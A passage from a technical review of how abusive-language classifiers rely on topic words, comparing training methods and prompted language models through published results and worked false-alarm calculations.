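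But some of these "topics" are direct evidence that a comment breaks the rules, rather than subjects. A native speaker who named the topics used labels such as "Targeted/personal insults" and "Spam4". About half of the blocked comments are spam, including advertisements for home working, and a classifier is supposed to recognise those.

Spam probably does not explain the whole improvement. It makes up a larger share of blocked comments in Lifestyle (77 percent) and Tech (70 percent) than in any other section. Yet adding topics to the text raised macro F1 by only 2.8 points in Lifestyle and 3.9 in Tech, compared with 4.4 overall and 5.0 in Sport.

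The subject of a comment can help a classifier interpret a term like "red card". In one of the team's examples, commenters often use football's red and yellow cards as a metaphor for being banned by the moderators. Moderators blocked 12 percent of the comments that used this metaphor, but only 5 percent of those that mentioned cards along with other sports topics, which were likely to be about actual football.

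The 2019 test data covers some new events, but it comes from the same newspaper, with the same sections and largely the same kinds of spam. Zosa and colleagues show that topic information remained useful for a year, but they did not test whether it helps on subjects absent from the topic model's training data.

### Carrying topics from one dataset to another

Bose, Illina and Fohr (2021), in *Generalisability of Topic Models in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection*, used a topic model to improve a classifier's performance on datasets it wasn't trained on. They started with HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive Reddit comments. They trained it on one of three Twitter datasets, with or without topic proportions from a 15-topic model, and tested it on the other two.

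Adding the topic proportions raised the average macro F1 across the six combinations from 60.0 to 61.5. When the team replaced the proportions with random numbers, the average was 59.4, so the gain did not come merely from having extra input. The experiment with participant counts lacked this kind of control.

Most of the gain comes from one combination of training and test data. When the classifier was trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested on the Davidson dataset, the score rose from 59.8 to 64.8. Scores for the other five combinations rose by an average of 0.8 points, though one fell slightly.

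In that one successful case, the topic model had learned topics from Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and Bose and colleagues named these topics "Sexism in sports" and "Cooking show". The model matched them to abusive tweets in the Davidson data, such as one insulting women who do not like to cook. HateBERT alone had missed this tweet, but the combined classifier caught it because of a link between cooking and abuse that came from one television programme in Waseem and Hovy's data.

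The paper's counts of correct answers imply that the test set had 2,090 abusive tweets and 387 harmless ones.

| Classifier | Abusive tweets caught | Harmless tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 1,267 (61%) | 47 (12%) |
| HateBERT with topics | 1,556 (74%) | 73 (19%) |

This trade-off is worthwhile when five in six tweets are abusive. On a platform where 1 percent of posts are abusive, the same rates would mean that, among 10,000 posts, the classifier with topics would catch about 14 more of the 100 abusive posts but wrongly flag about 665 more harmless ones. A higher score on a new dataset therefore does not by itself show that a classifier depends less on topic. Here, the classifier may have scored higher because it depended more on topic and so flagged more tweets, which raises the score when most tweets are abusive.

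### Accuracy or topic-independence

There is some evidence that reply structure and manner of address are useful independently of topic, because researchers tested them on other communities or held the subject nearly constant. Those tests were about predicting split votes and future attacks, which is related to detecting abuse but not the same task. For earlier messages, article titles and user records, the evidence is only about accuracy, and for the previous comment on Wikipedia, even evidence about accuracy is lacking. Topic proportions have been useful on later comments and other datasets, but they make a classifier use topic by design.

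| Kind of context | Study | Test on other subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and shape of replies | Hessel and Lee | Other Reddit communities | Less loss than with text, but lower accuracy overall |
| Politeness and type of opening remark | Zhang and colleagues | Same-page pairs, unseen pages | 61.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing |
| Participant count, whether people replied to each other | Canute and colleagues | None, only word removal | Smaller drop |
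| Previous comment and discussion title | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | None | No evidence of a gain |
| Earlier replies in the thread | Schmid and colleagues | None | Recall up by 1.2 to 3.4 points |
| Article title | Krejca and colleagues | None | Accuracy up by 3.8 points for a trained network, no gain for GPT-3.5 |
| Topic proportions | Zosa and colleagues | Later year, same newspaper | Macro F1 up by 4.4 points |
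| Topic proportions | Bose and colleagues | Other Twitter datasets | Macro F1 up by 1.5 points on average |

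## Training with several labels, and training against topic words

Researchers can also change how a classifier is trained, rather than adding conversation context to its input. Some train it to predict extra labels, such as whether a post is insulting or whom it attacks, hoping it will learn more about abuse than which topics attract it. Others try to make it rely less on topic words by hiding those words, changing which posts it trains on, or penalising it for encoding the topic.

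### One encoder, several answers

In multi-label training, a post can have several labels at once, such as "insulting" and "profane". Multi-task training is broader, because the tasks can differ in kind: one output might give a yes or no for abuse and another might choose among four kinds of sentiment. The usual design is the same for both. A shared network, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each label reads that list. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors:

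*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*L*ₖ

Each *L*ᵢ is the loss on one label, and *w*ᵢ sets how much that label counts. For a yes-or-no label with correct answer *y* (1 or 0) and predicted probability *p*, the loss is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. If a post is abusive but not profane, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for abuse and 0.3 for profanity, the losses are 0.22 and 0.36, which add up to 0.58 when both weights are 1. Training changes the encoder to reduce this total, so the encoder's output has to help predict both labels.

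Training with several labels could discourage topic shortcuts. If football posts are often abusive but no more profane than other posts, "football" helps predict abuse but not profanity, while a word like "brainless" may help predict several labels. Training an encoder on many labels could then make it more likely to represent the insult well.

But the formula doesn't prevent the model from using topic words as a shortcut. Each output layer has its own weights, so the abuse output can still use "football" even if the word is of little use for predicting profanity. And if football posts in the dataset are more abusive, more insulting and more outraged than the rest, using "football" lowers all three losses, so all three labels train the encoder to detect the topic.

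An extra label can also be an input, as the constructiveness and toxicity scores were in Canute and colleagues' experiment. An input label is needed for every new post, whereas a target label is needed only during training. The input label usually comes from another classifier, which may have topic problems of its own.

### Six labels for tweets on immigration

Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) argue for several labels in *It's Not Just Hate*, using a dataset of 40,136 US and UK tweets about immigration. Four of the labels mark incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two mark intolerance (discrimination and hostility). An angry tweet about a government agency can be profane without being intolerant, and a single "hate" label would hide that difference. Ten students labelled the tweets and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

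The team trained four transformers to predict the six labels and the two broader categories. The best reached a macro F1 of 77 on held-out tweets. The other test datasets only distinguish hate from everything else, so the team counted a text in them as hateful if the classifier predicted discrimination, hostility or intolerance in general.

| Test data | Best classifier trained on the new tweets | Earlier result for comparison |
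|---|---|---|
| HateEval, tweets on immigrants and women (macro F1) | 65 | 52 |
| HateCheck, sentences on immigrants (accuracy, %) | 71 | 71 |

The 13-point lead on HateEval is striking because the earlier classifier had trained on HateEval's own training data. The lead is hard to attribute to the six labels, though. Bianchi and colleagues also had 34,115 carefully labelled training tweets, and they did not train the same network on the same tweets with a single label, which would have isolated the labels' effect.

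These results also provide little evidence about topic, because both outside datasets concern immigration, at least in part, and so neither tests a new subject. Keyword searches found all the training tweets, so general immigration words are probably a weak clue to the label, whether there is one label or six.

### Topic as one of the labels

*A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the missing comparison, between the same networks trained with and without the extra labels. Native speakers labeled 13,717 YouTube comments in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Each comment is labeled as abusive or not, and has one of four sentiment labels and one of five topic labels (political, racial, sexist, religious or other). In joint training, the loss weights all eleven labels equally. The table gives macro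 F1 for abuse.

| Network | Trained on abuse only | Trained on all three tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiELECTRA-small | 82.33 | 84.21 | +1.88 |
| TiRoBERTa-base | 86.67 | 86.11 | −0.56 |
| AfriBERTa-base | 83.42 | 83.66 | +0.24 |
| Afro-XLMR-Large | 85.20 | 85.44 | +0.24 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 81.08 | 79.87 | −1.21 |

Joint training raised the average score over the three tasks for four of the five networks, so Gaim and colleagues are nearly right that it "consistently enhances performance" on that average. The claim isn't true of the abuse task, where the average change was 0.12 points, about one comment in a test set of 900, and the best network got five more comments wrong.

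Topic is one of the targets here, so joint training pushes the encoder to recognise it. This may be useful, since some remarks are abusive only when they are about certain subjects, but it is an odd way to make a classifier depend less on topic. The topic labels also describe more than subject matter, since labelling a comment "sexist" comes close to judging it abusive.

The main experiments do not include a topic test, though the dataset would suit one. Religious comments make up 17 percent of the test set but only 2 percent of the training set. Comparing the abuse scores on those 157 test comments with and without joint training would show whether the extra labels help on a topic that is rare in the training data.

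The newest of these datasets, I2-Hate, has even more labels. Singhal and Joshi (2026) present it in *When Words Wear Masks*. Three annotators labelled 3,296 hateful posts from X, choosing from seven possible labels for the writer's intent and eight for the likely harm. Singhal and Joshi trained separate multi-label classifiers for the two sets of labels, and the best reached macro F1 scores of 90 for intent and 83 for harm. They did not have the computing power to try multi-task training. Their main experiments did not include a topic test, and a topic test for false alarms would be impossible on this dataset alone because every post in it is hateful.

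I2-Hate shows how closely extra labels can overlap. The intent "threat and intimidation" has a correlation of 0.63 with the harm "incitement to violence", and "derisive trolling" has a correlation of 0.52 with "disruption of public discourse". When two labels occur together that often, a word that predicts one will tend to predict the other, so adding the second label does little to stop a classifier from relying on that word.

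### Learning identities and unlearning them

In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) compared training a classifier to recognise a feature with training it to forget that feature. They used comments from Civil Comments labelled for toxicity and for 24 identities, such as "Muslim" or "female". In this dataset, 61 percent of toxic comments mention an identity, compared with 40 percent of non-toxic comments.

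Their network is a BERT encoder with four outputs. One predicts toxicity. The others predict whether the comment mentions any identity (*O*), which of five classes the identity belongs to, such as religion or gender (*C*), and which of the 24 identities it is (*I*). At each step of training, the encoder's weights θ change as follows:

θ ← θ − η( ∂*L*ₜₒₓ/∂θ − λ₁ ∂*L*_O/∂θ − λ₂ ∂*L*_C/∂θ − λ₃ ∂*L*_I/∂θ )

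Here η is the step size. The sign of each λ determines how the corresponding output affects the encoder. When λ is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the update changes the encoder to improve that output's predictions, as in ordinary multi-task training. When λ is positive, the update changes the encoder to make those predictions worse, while the output layer is still trained to improve them. This is adversarial training, and the output is called the adversary. When λ is zero, the output has no effect on the encoder.

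Training the classifier to detect identity mentions as well as toxicity did not improve its toxicity detection. Joint training raised F1 for identity mentions from 59 to 93, but F1 for toxicity went from 64 to 63. The plain classifier's 59 does not show that it had learned to detect identity mentions, because about 42 percent of comments contain one and always answering "yes" would also score 59. Training the classifier to unlearn the same feature also gave a toxicity F1 of 63, so on familiar data it evidently detects toxicity about equally well with or without that feature.

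To test generalisation, the team removed every comment that mentions a religion from the training data, then tested on 7,514 comments that do mention one. This is close to an unseen-topic test, and none of the other three multi-label studies includes a similar test in its main experiments. The table gives F1 for toxicity.

| Training | Comments not about religion | Comments about religion |
|---|---|---|
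| Toxicity only | 65 | 57 |
| Against any mention of identity | 58 | 57 |
| Against specific identities | 64 | 59 |
| Against specific identities, for mentions and classes | 62 | 58 |
| Against identities and classes, for mentions | 63 | 58 |

Unlearning specific identities raised scores on religious comments by one or two points but lowered them by one to three points on the rest. Unlearning identity altogether lowered scores by seven points and brought no gains. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that a classifier should detect that a comment has a target without identifying which one.

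Most of the eight-point gap between the two kinds of comment probably has nothing to do with unfamiliarity, because even a classifier trained on all the comments, including religious ones, scored only 60 on those mentioning Christians and 59 on those mentioning Muslims. There may have been only about three points to win back, so a gain of two would be a good result. But the team trained each classifier only once, and differences of one or two points could come from the random starting weights.

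The gain also didn't carry over to other datasets. Across nine of them, the plain classifier averaged 61 and the corrected ones averaged 60 or 61. On tweets about Asian people, the plain classifier scored 22 and all the corrected ones scored lower, between 17 and 21.

### Hiding words in the training posts

A simpler way to stop a classifier from learning a word is to remove the word from its training posts. Ramponi and Tonelli tried this in two ways with the words they had classed as spurious. One version deletes the words, and the other replaces them all with a single placeholder that appears in neither BERT's pretraining data nor the test posts. Both versions leave the test posts unchanged, unlike a word-removal test, so the score measures performance on ordinary text.

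They trained BERT on posts from each of four platforms (Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront) and tested each classifier on all four, with three runs each. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless posts containing a listed identity term that the classifier flagged.

| Change to the training data | Macro F1, same platform | False alarms (%) | Macro F1, other platforms | False alarms (%) |
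|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.57 | 17.35 | 63.98 | 23.62 |
| Identity terms deleted | 72.00 | 13.34 | 62.61 | 17.20 |
| Identity terms masked | 72.31 | 9.11 | 62.03 | 11.80 |
| Other spurious words deleted | 72.67 | 17.99 | 63.90 | 25.63 |
| Other spurious words masked | 72.83 | 16.53 | 63.90 | 23.16 |

Masking identity terms with a placeholder roughly halved the false alarms, even on platforms the classifier had not trained on. Deleting the terms worked less well. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that after deletion the classifier associates the surrounding words with hate instead, whereas after masking it associates the placeholder with hate, and the placeholder never appears in test posts.

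The last two rows are more relevant to topic, and their results are disappointing. Masking the other spurious words did not change macro F1 on new platforms. But few of those words identify a subject, so this is a weak test of masking topic words. We can't infer from it how masking "football" and "commentator" would affect a classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

Sorting the words by hand seems worthwhile. Schäfer and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline but selected the words with a fixed PMI threshold instead. They selected 751 words, and F1 for toxicity fell from 64 to 55. For the label "Muslim", the selected words included "mosque" and "quran", but also "world" and "europe", which scored higher than either.

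### Choosing which posts to train on

Filtering removes whole posts and requires no list of words. The idea is that a post even a crude classifier gets right may contain a shortcut, so a classifier trained without such posts should rely less on shortcuts.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of filtering about 86,000 of the Founta tweets down to a third. AFLite repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards the posts that most of them label correctly. DataMaps trains a single network and records the probability it gives each post's correct label over the course of training. A post is "easy" if that probability stays high, "hard" if it stays low, and "ambiguous" if it swings up and down. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on each selection.

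| Training data | F1, all test tweets | False alarms on tweets with identity terms (%) | Correlation between identity terms and toxicity in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 92.3 | 10.2 | 0.045 |
| Random third | 92.2 | 9.3 | 0.035 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 11.3 | 0.043 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.5 | 7.4 | 0.013 |
| Hard third | 92.6 | 6.3 | 0.008 |
| Easy third | 91.9 | 5.9 | 0.077 |

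Training on the hard third reduced false alarms with no loss of F1. The random third, a control, shows that the classifier could do without two-thirds of the tweets, whichever ones they were, which makes maintaining F1 less impressive. But false alarms fell much more with the hard third than with the random third, and that difference appears to come from the selection.

The bottom row does not fit the explanation. The easy tweets have the strongest link between identity terms and toxicity, yet the classifier trained on them had the fewest false alarms. However, it was worse at classifying tweets with identity terms overall (an F1 of 86.8, down from 89.8). Zhou and colleagues conclude that weakening an association in the data does not necessarily weaken it in the classifier.

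They also tried a method that targets a known set of suspect words, such as swear words. It trains two models together, one on only those words and the other on the whole text. The first model accounts for whatever the suspect words predict, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers then discard the first model. This cut false alarms on tweets with swear words from 65 to 44 percent, but overall F1 fell from 92.3 to 85.6. On a set of 3,000 sentences whose toxic examples contain almost no swear words, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", this method beat ordinary training but filtering did not, and all the classifiers did badly.

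Filtering worked less well elsewhere. When Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the most ambiguous third of their posts, macro F1 on other platforms fell from 63.98 to 62.85, and false alarms rose from 23.6 to 26.0 percent. They had first removed duplicates, including almost 11,000 from the Founta tweets, and they warn that duplicates could distort such results.

Zhou and colleagues became more interested in correcting labels than in filtering. As a trial, they had GPT-3 rewrite toxic tweets in African American English as white-aligned English, and they changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless. Relabelling 954 tweets this way reduced the false alarm rate on that dialect from 16.8 to 12.7 percent, more than any filter did. They advise against using GPT-3 like this in practice. Correcting labels matters for topic too, since none of the methods in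 this section can repair a dataset whose annotators marked harmless remarks about a cooking show as sexist.

### Giving posts different weights

If "football" occurs in 80 abusive posts and 20 harmless ones, a researcher could count each harmless post four times, and the word would no longer predict the label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, did this for thousands of words at once. They looked for a weight *q*ᵢ for every training example *i* such that, for each word *j* and label *y*,

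(total weight of examples with word *j* and label *y*) / (total weight of examples with word *j*) = 1 / (number of labels)

The researchers compute the weights that come closest to meeting all these conditions, then multiply each example's loss by its weight. The tasks were natural language inference and spotting duplicate questions. No single word should predict the answer in either task, unlike in abuse detection, so the researchers did not have to separate insults from topic words.

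Some words need extreme weights. In SNLI, an inference dataset, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 examples labelled "contradiction" and in 13 with the other two labels combined. To balance the three labels for this word alone, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a "contradiction" example, so the network would be learning repeatedly from the same few sentences.

The table shows how far the labels were from balance, on average, before and after reweighting. Zero would mean perfect balance.

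| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

(On a fourth dataset, MNLI, which was nearly balanced to begin with, the method made single words worse.)

Weighting the posts to balance single words unbalanced pairs of words. In the football example, suppose "football tickets" occurs in ten of the abusive posts and ten of the harmless ones, so it doesn't help predict the label. Once each harmless post counts four times, 80 percent of the pair's weight is on the harmless side, and the classifier can use the pair as a new shortcut. A phrase that occurs only in abusive posts remains a perfect clue whatever the weights.

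Serrano and colleagues then tested whether the trained networks were still biased. Among test examples containing the most lopsided words, they compared accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with a different label. For RoBERTa on SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias was weaker after reweighting but still very strong (*p* of at most 0.000012). On QNLI, the evidence had been borderline and disappeared after reweighting. Smaller networks trained from scratch were biased on all three datasets, so the bias cannot all have come from RoBERTa's pretraining text. A *p*-value reflects the strength of the evidence for a bias rather than the bias's size, so reweighting may have helped more than these figures suggest. Accuracy on the validation data changed by only about a point.

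For topic words this is discouraging, since a method that balances "football" may leave "football commentator" as informative as ever.

### An adversary that looks for the topic

In *Topics to Avoid* (2019), Kumar, Wintner and colleagues targeted the topic as a whole. They worked on native-language identification, where a classifier predicts a writer's first language from their English text. The classifier should rely on grammar and word choice, but it tends to predict Swedish when a text mentions Sweden.

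The method has four steps:

1. Compute log-odds scores for how strongly each word goes with each language. The top words are nearly all places, politicians and the like.
2. Use the scores to give every text a topic profile *t*, a set of proportions that add up to 1. A text full of words like "Stockholm" gets a high proportion for the Swedish topic.
3. Train an adversary *a* to recover the profile from the encoder's output *h*(*x*).
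4. Hold the adversary fixed and train the encoder and the classifier *c* to predict the language *y* while leaving the adversary with nothing better than a uniform guess *u*. Then go back to step 3.

With CE for cross-entropy, a measure of how far a prediction is from its target, the two alternating goals are:

adversary: minimise CE( *a*(*h*(*x*)), *t* )

encoder and classifier: minimise CE( *c*(*h*(*x*)), *y* ) + CE( *a*(*h*(*x*)), *u* )

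At first, the encoder still stored the topic, but in a different form that the current adversary couldn't detect. A retrained adversary could detect it again. Kumar and colleagues therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and picked one at random at each step, which makes it harder for the encoder to store the topic in a form that none of them can detect.

They tested the method on essays by learners of English from eleven language backgrounds, holding out each of eight essay questions in turn. They also tested it on Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages, where they trained on forums about Europe and also tested on unrelated forums. The table gives accuracy in percent.

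| Training | Essays, familiar questions | Essays, new question | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Against topic, log-odds profiles | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |
| Against topic, profiles from a topic model | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Reversed gradients, log-odds profiles | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |

On the essays, the method gained two points on new questions, as intended, and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit, it lost about three points on new forums and nearly four on familiar ones. The bottom row uses the same kind of training that Schäfer and colleagues used without trouble. Kumar and colleagues say this training can work with yes-or-no features but not with a set of proportions.

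In the Reddit study, the researchers also tested both classifiers after masking the 20 strongest words for each language in the test posts. The ordinary classifier's score fell by 19.7 points on the Europe forums and 4.7 on the others, while the score of the classifier trained against topic fell by only 10.1 and 1.3. The usual reading is that the second classifier depends far less on topic, yet it did worse than the ordinary one on unmasked posts from the unfamiliar forums. People from Sweden presumably mention Sweden wherever they post, so the word is useful evidence even on those forums, and a classifier that has unlearned it loses accuracy. Canute and colleagues' claim of robustness also rests on a smaller drop after word removal.

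The unlearning was also incomplete. Attention weights suggested that the new classifier used only function words such as "the" and "in", but a second method of ranking words still put "greece", "romania" and "finland" near the top.

Using this method for abuse detection would first require separating topic words from abusive ones, as for a removal test. The method builds its topic profiles from the words most strongly associated with the label. These are place names in native-language identification but insults in the Founta tweets, so training an encoder to discard them would remove evidence of abuse.

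### Practising on the telling words

Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *[MASK]ED*. Instead of suppressing words that are strongly tied to a label or a topic, they make the network practise on them. BERT originally learned by guessing words hidden at random in ordinary text, and researchers often continue this exercise on text from their own field before they train on labels. Niaouri and colleagues first score every word, either by PMI with the labels or by how typical it is of a topic in BERTopic. Then they hide the highest-scoring words, or hide words at random but make mistakes on high-scoring ones cost more:

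loss = Σ ( −*w*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | the visible text) ) / number of hidden words

Here *x*ₜ is a hidden word and *w*ₜ is its score. The idea is that one word can occur in several kinds of harmful text and in harmless text, so a network that has to guess it from many contexts should learn to tell those contexts apart. The paper uses a collection of 13 English datasets, about 500,000 texts in all, and reports consistent improvements on ten datasets.

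This might reduce dependence on topic. If the network sees "football" in both praise and insults, it may learn to rely on the surrounding words. But if nearly every "football" in the data appears in abuse, extra training could just as well strengthen the link between them. Scores on familiar datasets could improve in either case, so only a test on topics left out of training could tell the two apart.

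The same paper proposes a label-correction method that would be risky on a dataset with topic bias. For each text, the method finds the highest-scoring word and checks which label that word usually goes with. If the text has a different label, the method changes the label or drops the text. Niaouri and colleagues allow for a person to review the words first. Without that review, the method would relabel a harmless tweet in Waseem and Hovy's collection as abusive, or drop it, if its top word was "football". This would remove the few examples that could train a classifier not to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

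### Gains on new data, losses on the old

The table compares the change in score on the original kind of test data with the change on new data. Figures are in points of F1 or macro F1, except for Kumar and colleagues, who report accuracy.

| Method | Study | Change on familiar data | Change on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on abuse, sentiment and topic (best network) | Gaim and colleagues | −0.6 | Not reported |
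| Training against specific identities | Schäfer and colleagues | −1 | +2 on religion, 0 on nine other datasets |
| Masking identity terms | Ramponi and Tonelli | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Masking other spurious words | Ramponi and Tonelli | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Keeping the ambiguous third | Ramponi and Tonelli | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Keeping the hard third | Zhou and colleagues | +0.3 | No gain on the challenge sentences |
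| Training against topic, essays | Kumar and colleagues | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Training against topic, Reddit | Kumar and colleagues | −3.7 | −2.8 |

Some loss on familiar data is expected, and even welcome, if the old score came partly from shortcuts. Ideally, a clear gain on new data would accompany that loss. Only two rows show such a gain, each of about two points and each from adversarial training. In both cases, the same method brought no gain on a second kind of new data. Neither gain concerns topic words in abuse detection, since one is about identities and the other about native languages.

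Whether a trade-off like Schäfer and colleagues' is worthwhile depends on the posts the classifier will be used on. If it loses one point on familiar subjects and gains two on unfamiliar ones, it does better overall once more than roughly a third of the posts are on unfamiliar subjects. A platform where the news changes every week might well exceed that share, while a forum about one hobby probably would not.

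F1 also doesn't reflect the best result in the table. On new platforms, masking identity terms lowered F1 by two points but halved the rate at which classifiers wrongly flagged harmless posts that mention one of the listed groups, from about 2,360 in 10,000 to about 1,180. Ramponi and Tonelli don't report how much more hate the masked classifiers missed, and a moderator would need that number before choosing between them and the ordinary ones.

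## Language models that classify from instructions

A general language model can judge a post without any training on labelled posts. In zero-shot classification, a developer writes a prompt that describes abuse, adds the post and asks for a verdict. In few-shot classification, the prompt also contains some posts with their correct labels, but the model itself stays the same. (The GPT-3 model in Canute and colleagues' experiment was neither, because they had fine-tuned it on their conversations.)

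A zero-shot model is not fitted to Waseem and Hovy's tweets, so it has no training step in which to learn that dataset's association between football and abuse. It could still associate some subjects with abuse from its pre-training text. Safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, could also make it more likely to flag any post about certain subjects. Most abuse datasets are public, so the pre-training text may have included the test posts and their labels, in which case a high score would partly reflect memorization.

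### An early test on the football tweets

Jin and colleagues included a zero-shot model in their comparison of random and chronological splits. They gave OpenAssistant, an open model with 30 billion parameters, a one-line instruction to identify whether a text was abusive, without defining "abusive". The table gives macro F1.

| Classifier | Waseem and Hovy, random | Waseem and Hovy, chronological | Founta, random | Founta, chronological |
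|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.18 | 63.15 | 84.16 | 85.42 |
| RoBERTa | 83.26 | 66.33 | 88.49 | 87.99 |
| RoBERTa already trained on hate datasets | 87.64 | 74.71 | 92.09 | 91.39 |
| OpenAssistant, zero-shot | 64.26 | 71.48 | 70.54 | 70.77 |

OpenAssistant did no worse on later tweets, and on the chronological split of Waseem and Hovy's data it beat two of the three trained classifiers. It scored lowest in every other test, by at least 14 points in all but one comparison.

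Jin and colleagues expected its scores on the two splits to be almost equal because both datasets predate its training. That held for Founta, but the score rose by 7.22 points on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They suggest that the later tweets are more openly abusive, since 8.40 percent of them contain a swear word, compared with 5.60 percent in the random test set.

This explanation does not fit the model's errors well. If about 31.6 percent of the tweets are abusive, as Steimel and colleagues' majority baseline implies, the published accuracy and recall figures imply these rates:

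| | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets caught | 88% | 85% |
| Harmless tweets wrongly flagged | 47% | 34% |

The model caught slightly less of the abuse, even though more of it was open and should have been easier to catch. The score rose because the model flagged fewer harmless tweets. The harmless tweets in the two test sets may differ in subject, but Jin and colleagues do not break down the errors by topic. A model that flags between a third and a half of harmless tweets could be relying heavily on topic, even though its score holds up over time.

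### Definitions and examples in the prompt

A more detailed prompt does not necessarily stop a model from flagging too much. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open models a definition, four labelled examples and an instruction to answer "no" if unsure. The table shows results for two of the models on single sentences, with false-alarm rates derived from the published precision and recall.

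| Dataset | Actually harmful (%) | Llama-3-8B: flagged (%) | Llama-3-8B: false alarms (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: flagged (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC, hate speech | 38 | 71 | 60 | 46 | 31 |
| OffensEval, offensive language | 33 | 69 | 58 | 47 | 32 |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments | 11 | 37 | 30 | 22 | 13 |

These false alarms could come from reliance on topic or from a general tendency to answer "yes". The models also depend on explicit wording. On a balanced version of OffensEval, Qwen2.5 detected 87 percent of explicitly offensive sentences but only 59 percent of implicitly offensive ones.

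When Ghorbanpour and Fraser instead gave the models long numbered lists and asked which sentences were harmful, the share of sentences the models flagged came much closer to the true share. However, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences as more harmless ones were added. The researchers drew the sentences at random, so the lists had no common subject, unlike the real threads that changed models' verdicts in Schmid and colleagues' study.

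Few-shot prompts can contain far more than four examples. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) used up to 128 for a single task. With the best of many combinations of example number and selection method, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 97.1 on toxic comments, compared with 96.9 for a BERT classifier fine-tuned on 4,000 comments. Reporting only the best combination favours Llama slightly.

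If most of the abusive examples in a prompt are about football, the model can learn to associate football with abuse, much as a classifier does when trained on similarly skewed data. Zhang and colleagues balanced their examples by label but did not test balancing them by topic.

One test left a whole kind of harm, toxic comments, out of the examples in the prompts. The harmful examples were spam and negative film reviews, yet Llama still flagged more than 98 percent of toxic comments once there were enough examples. This figure is recall, so it does not count false alarms on harmless comments from the same source.

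False alarms mattered more on 3,000 posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network. Given 48 examples from the public datasets, Llama had an F1 for harmful content of 79.5 on the Mastodon posts, compared with 88.7 on the datasets' own test posts.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmful posts caught (%) | Harmless posts wrongly flagged (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 88.3 | 20.3 | 79.5 |
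| Mastodon posts | 83.6 | 22.4 | 77.0 |
| Mastodon posts, each with a reason for its label | 80.0 | 1.9 | 87.5 |

Llama flagged only 16 percent of posts in a first pass, but half of the test posts were drawn from that group, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower on an ordinary sample. Even so, adding reasons made a large difference. Reasons may focus the model on what a writer is doing rather than on the subject, or they may just make it less likely to flag any post. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a breakdown by topic.

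Zhang and colleagues also let the model give several labels to one post, using examples with reasons. It chose exactly the right set for 70.7 percent of posts, and F1 for "toxic" was 83.7, compared with 56.3 when it had to choose a single label. Much of that gain probably comes from fairer scoring. Annotators had marked 339 posts as both negative and toxic, and under the single-label rule a model that chose the "wrong" one of the two was marked as mistaken. The experiment does not show that allowing several labels made the model less dependent on topic.

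### Swapping the group in the same sentence

The most direct recent evidence concerns identity terms. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck and filled each with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026 they ran the sentences through four current models. For each group, they calculated an excess error:

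excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, a difference must come from the name of the group.

| Model | Hateful templates where the verdict depends on the group (%) | Excess misses, women (points) | The same, with a definition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
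| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, changed its verdict in only 0.9 percent of hateful templates. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones) above 95 percent, so that measure does not reveal these gaps.

Many fine-tuned classifiers treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. These models err in the opposite direction and miss hate against women. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike rather than hate, but flagged the same sentence about trans people. In 22 of 30 templates where it missed hate against women, its stated reason was that the text was not an attack or was only a personal one, while its reason for at least one other group cited protected status. The stated reasons may not be the actual causes of the verdicts, but they suggest possible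 causes to investigate.

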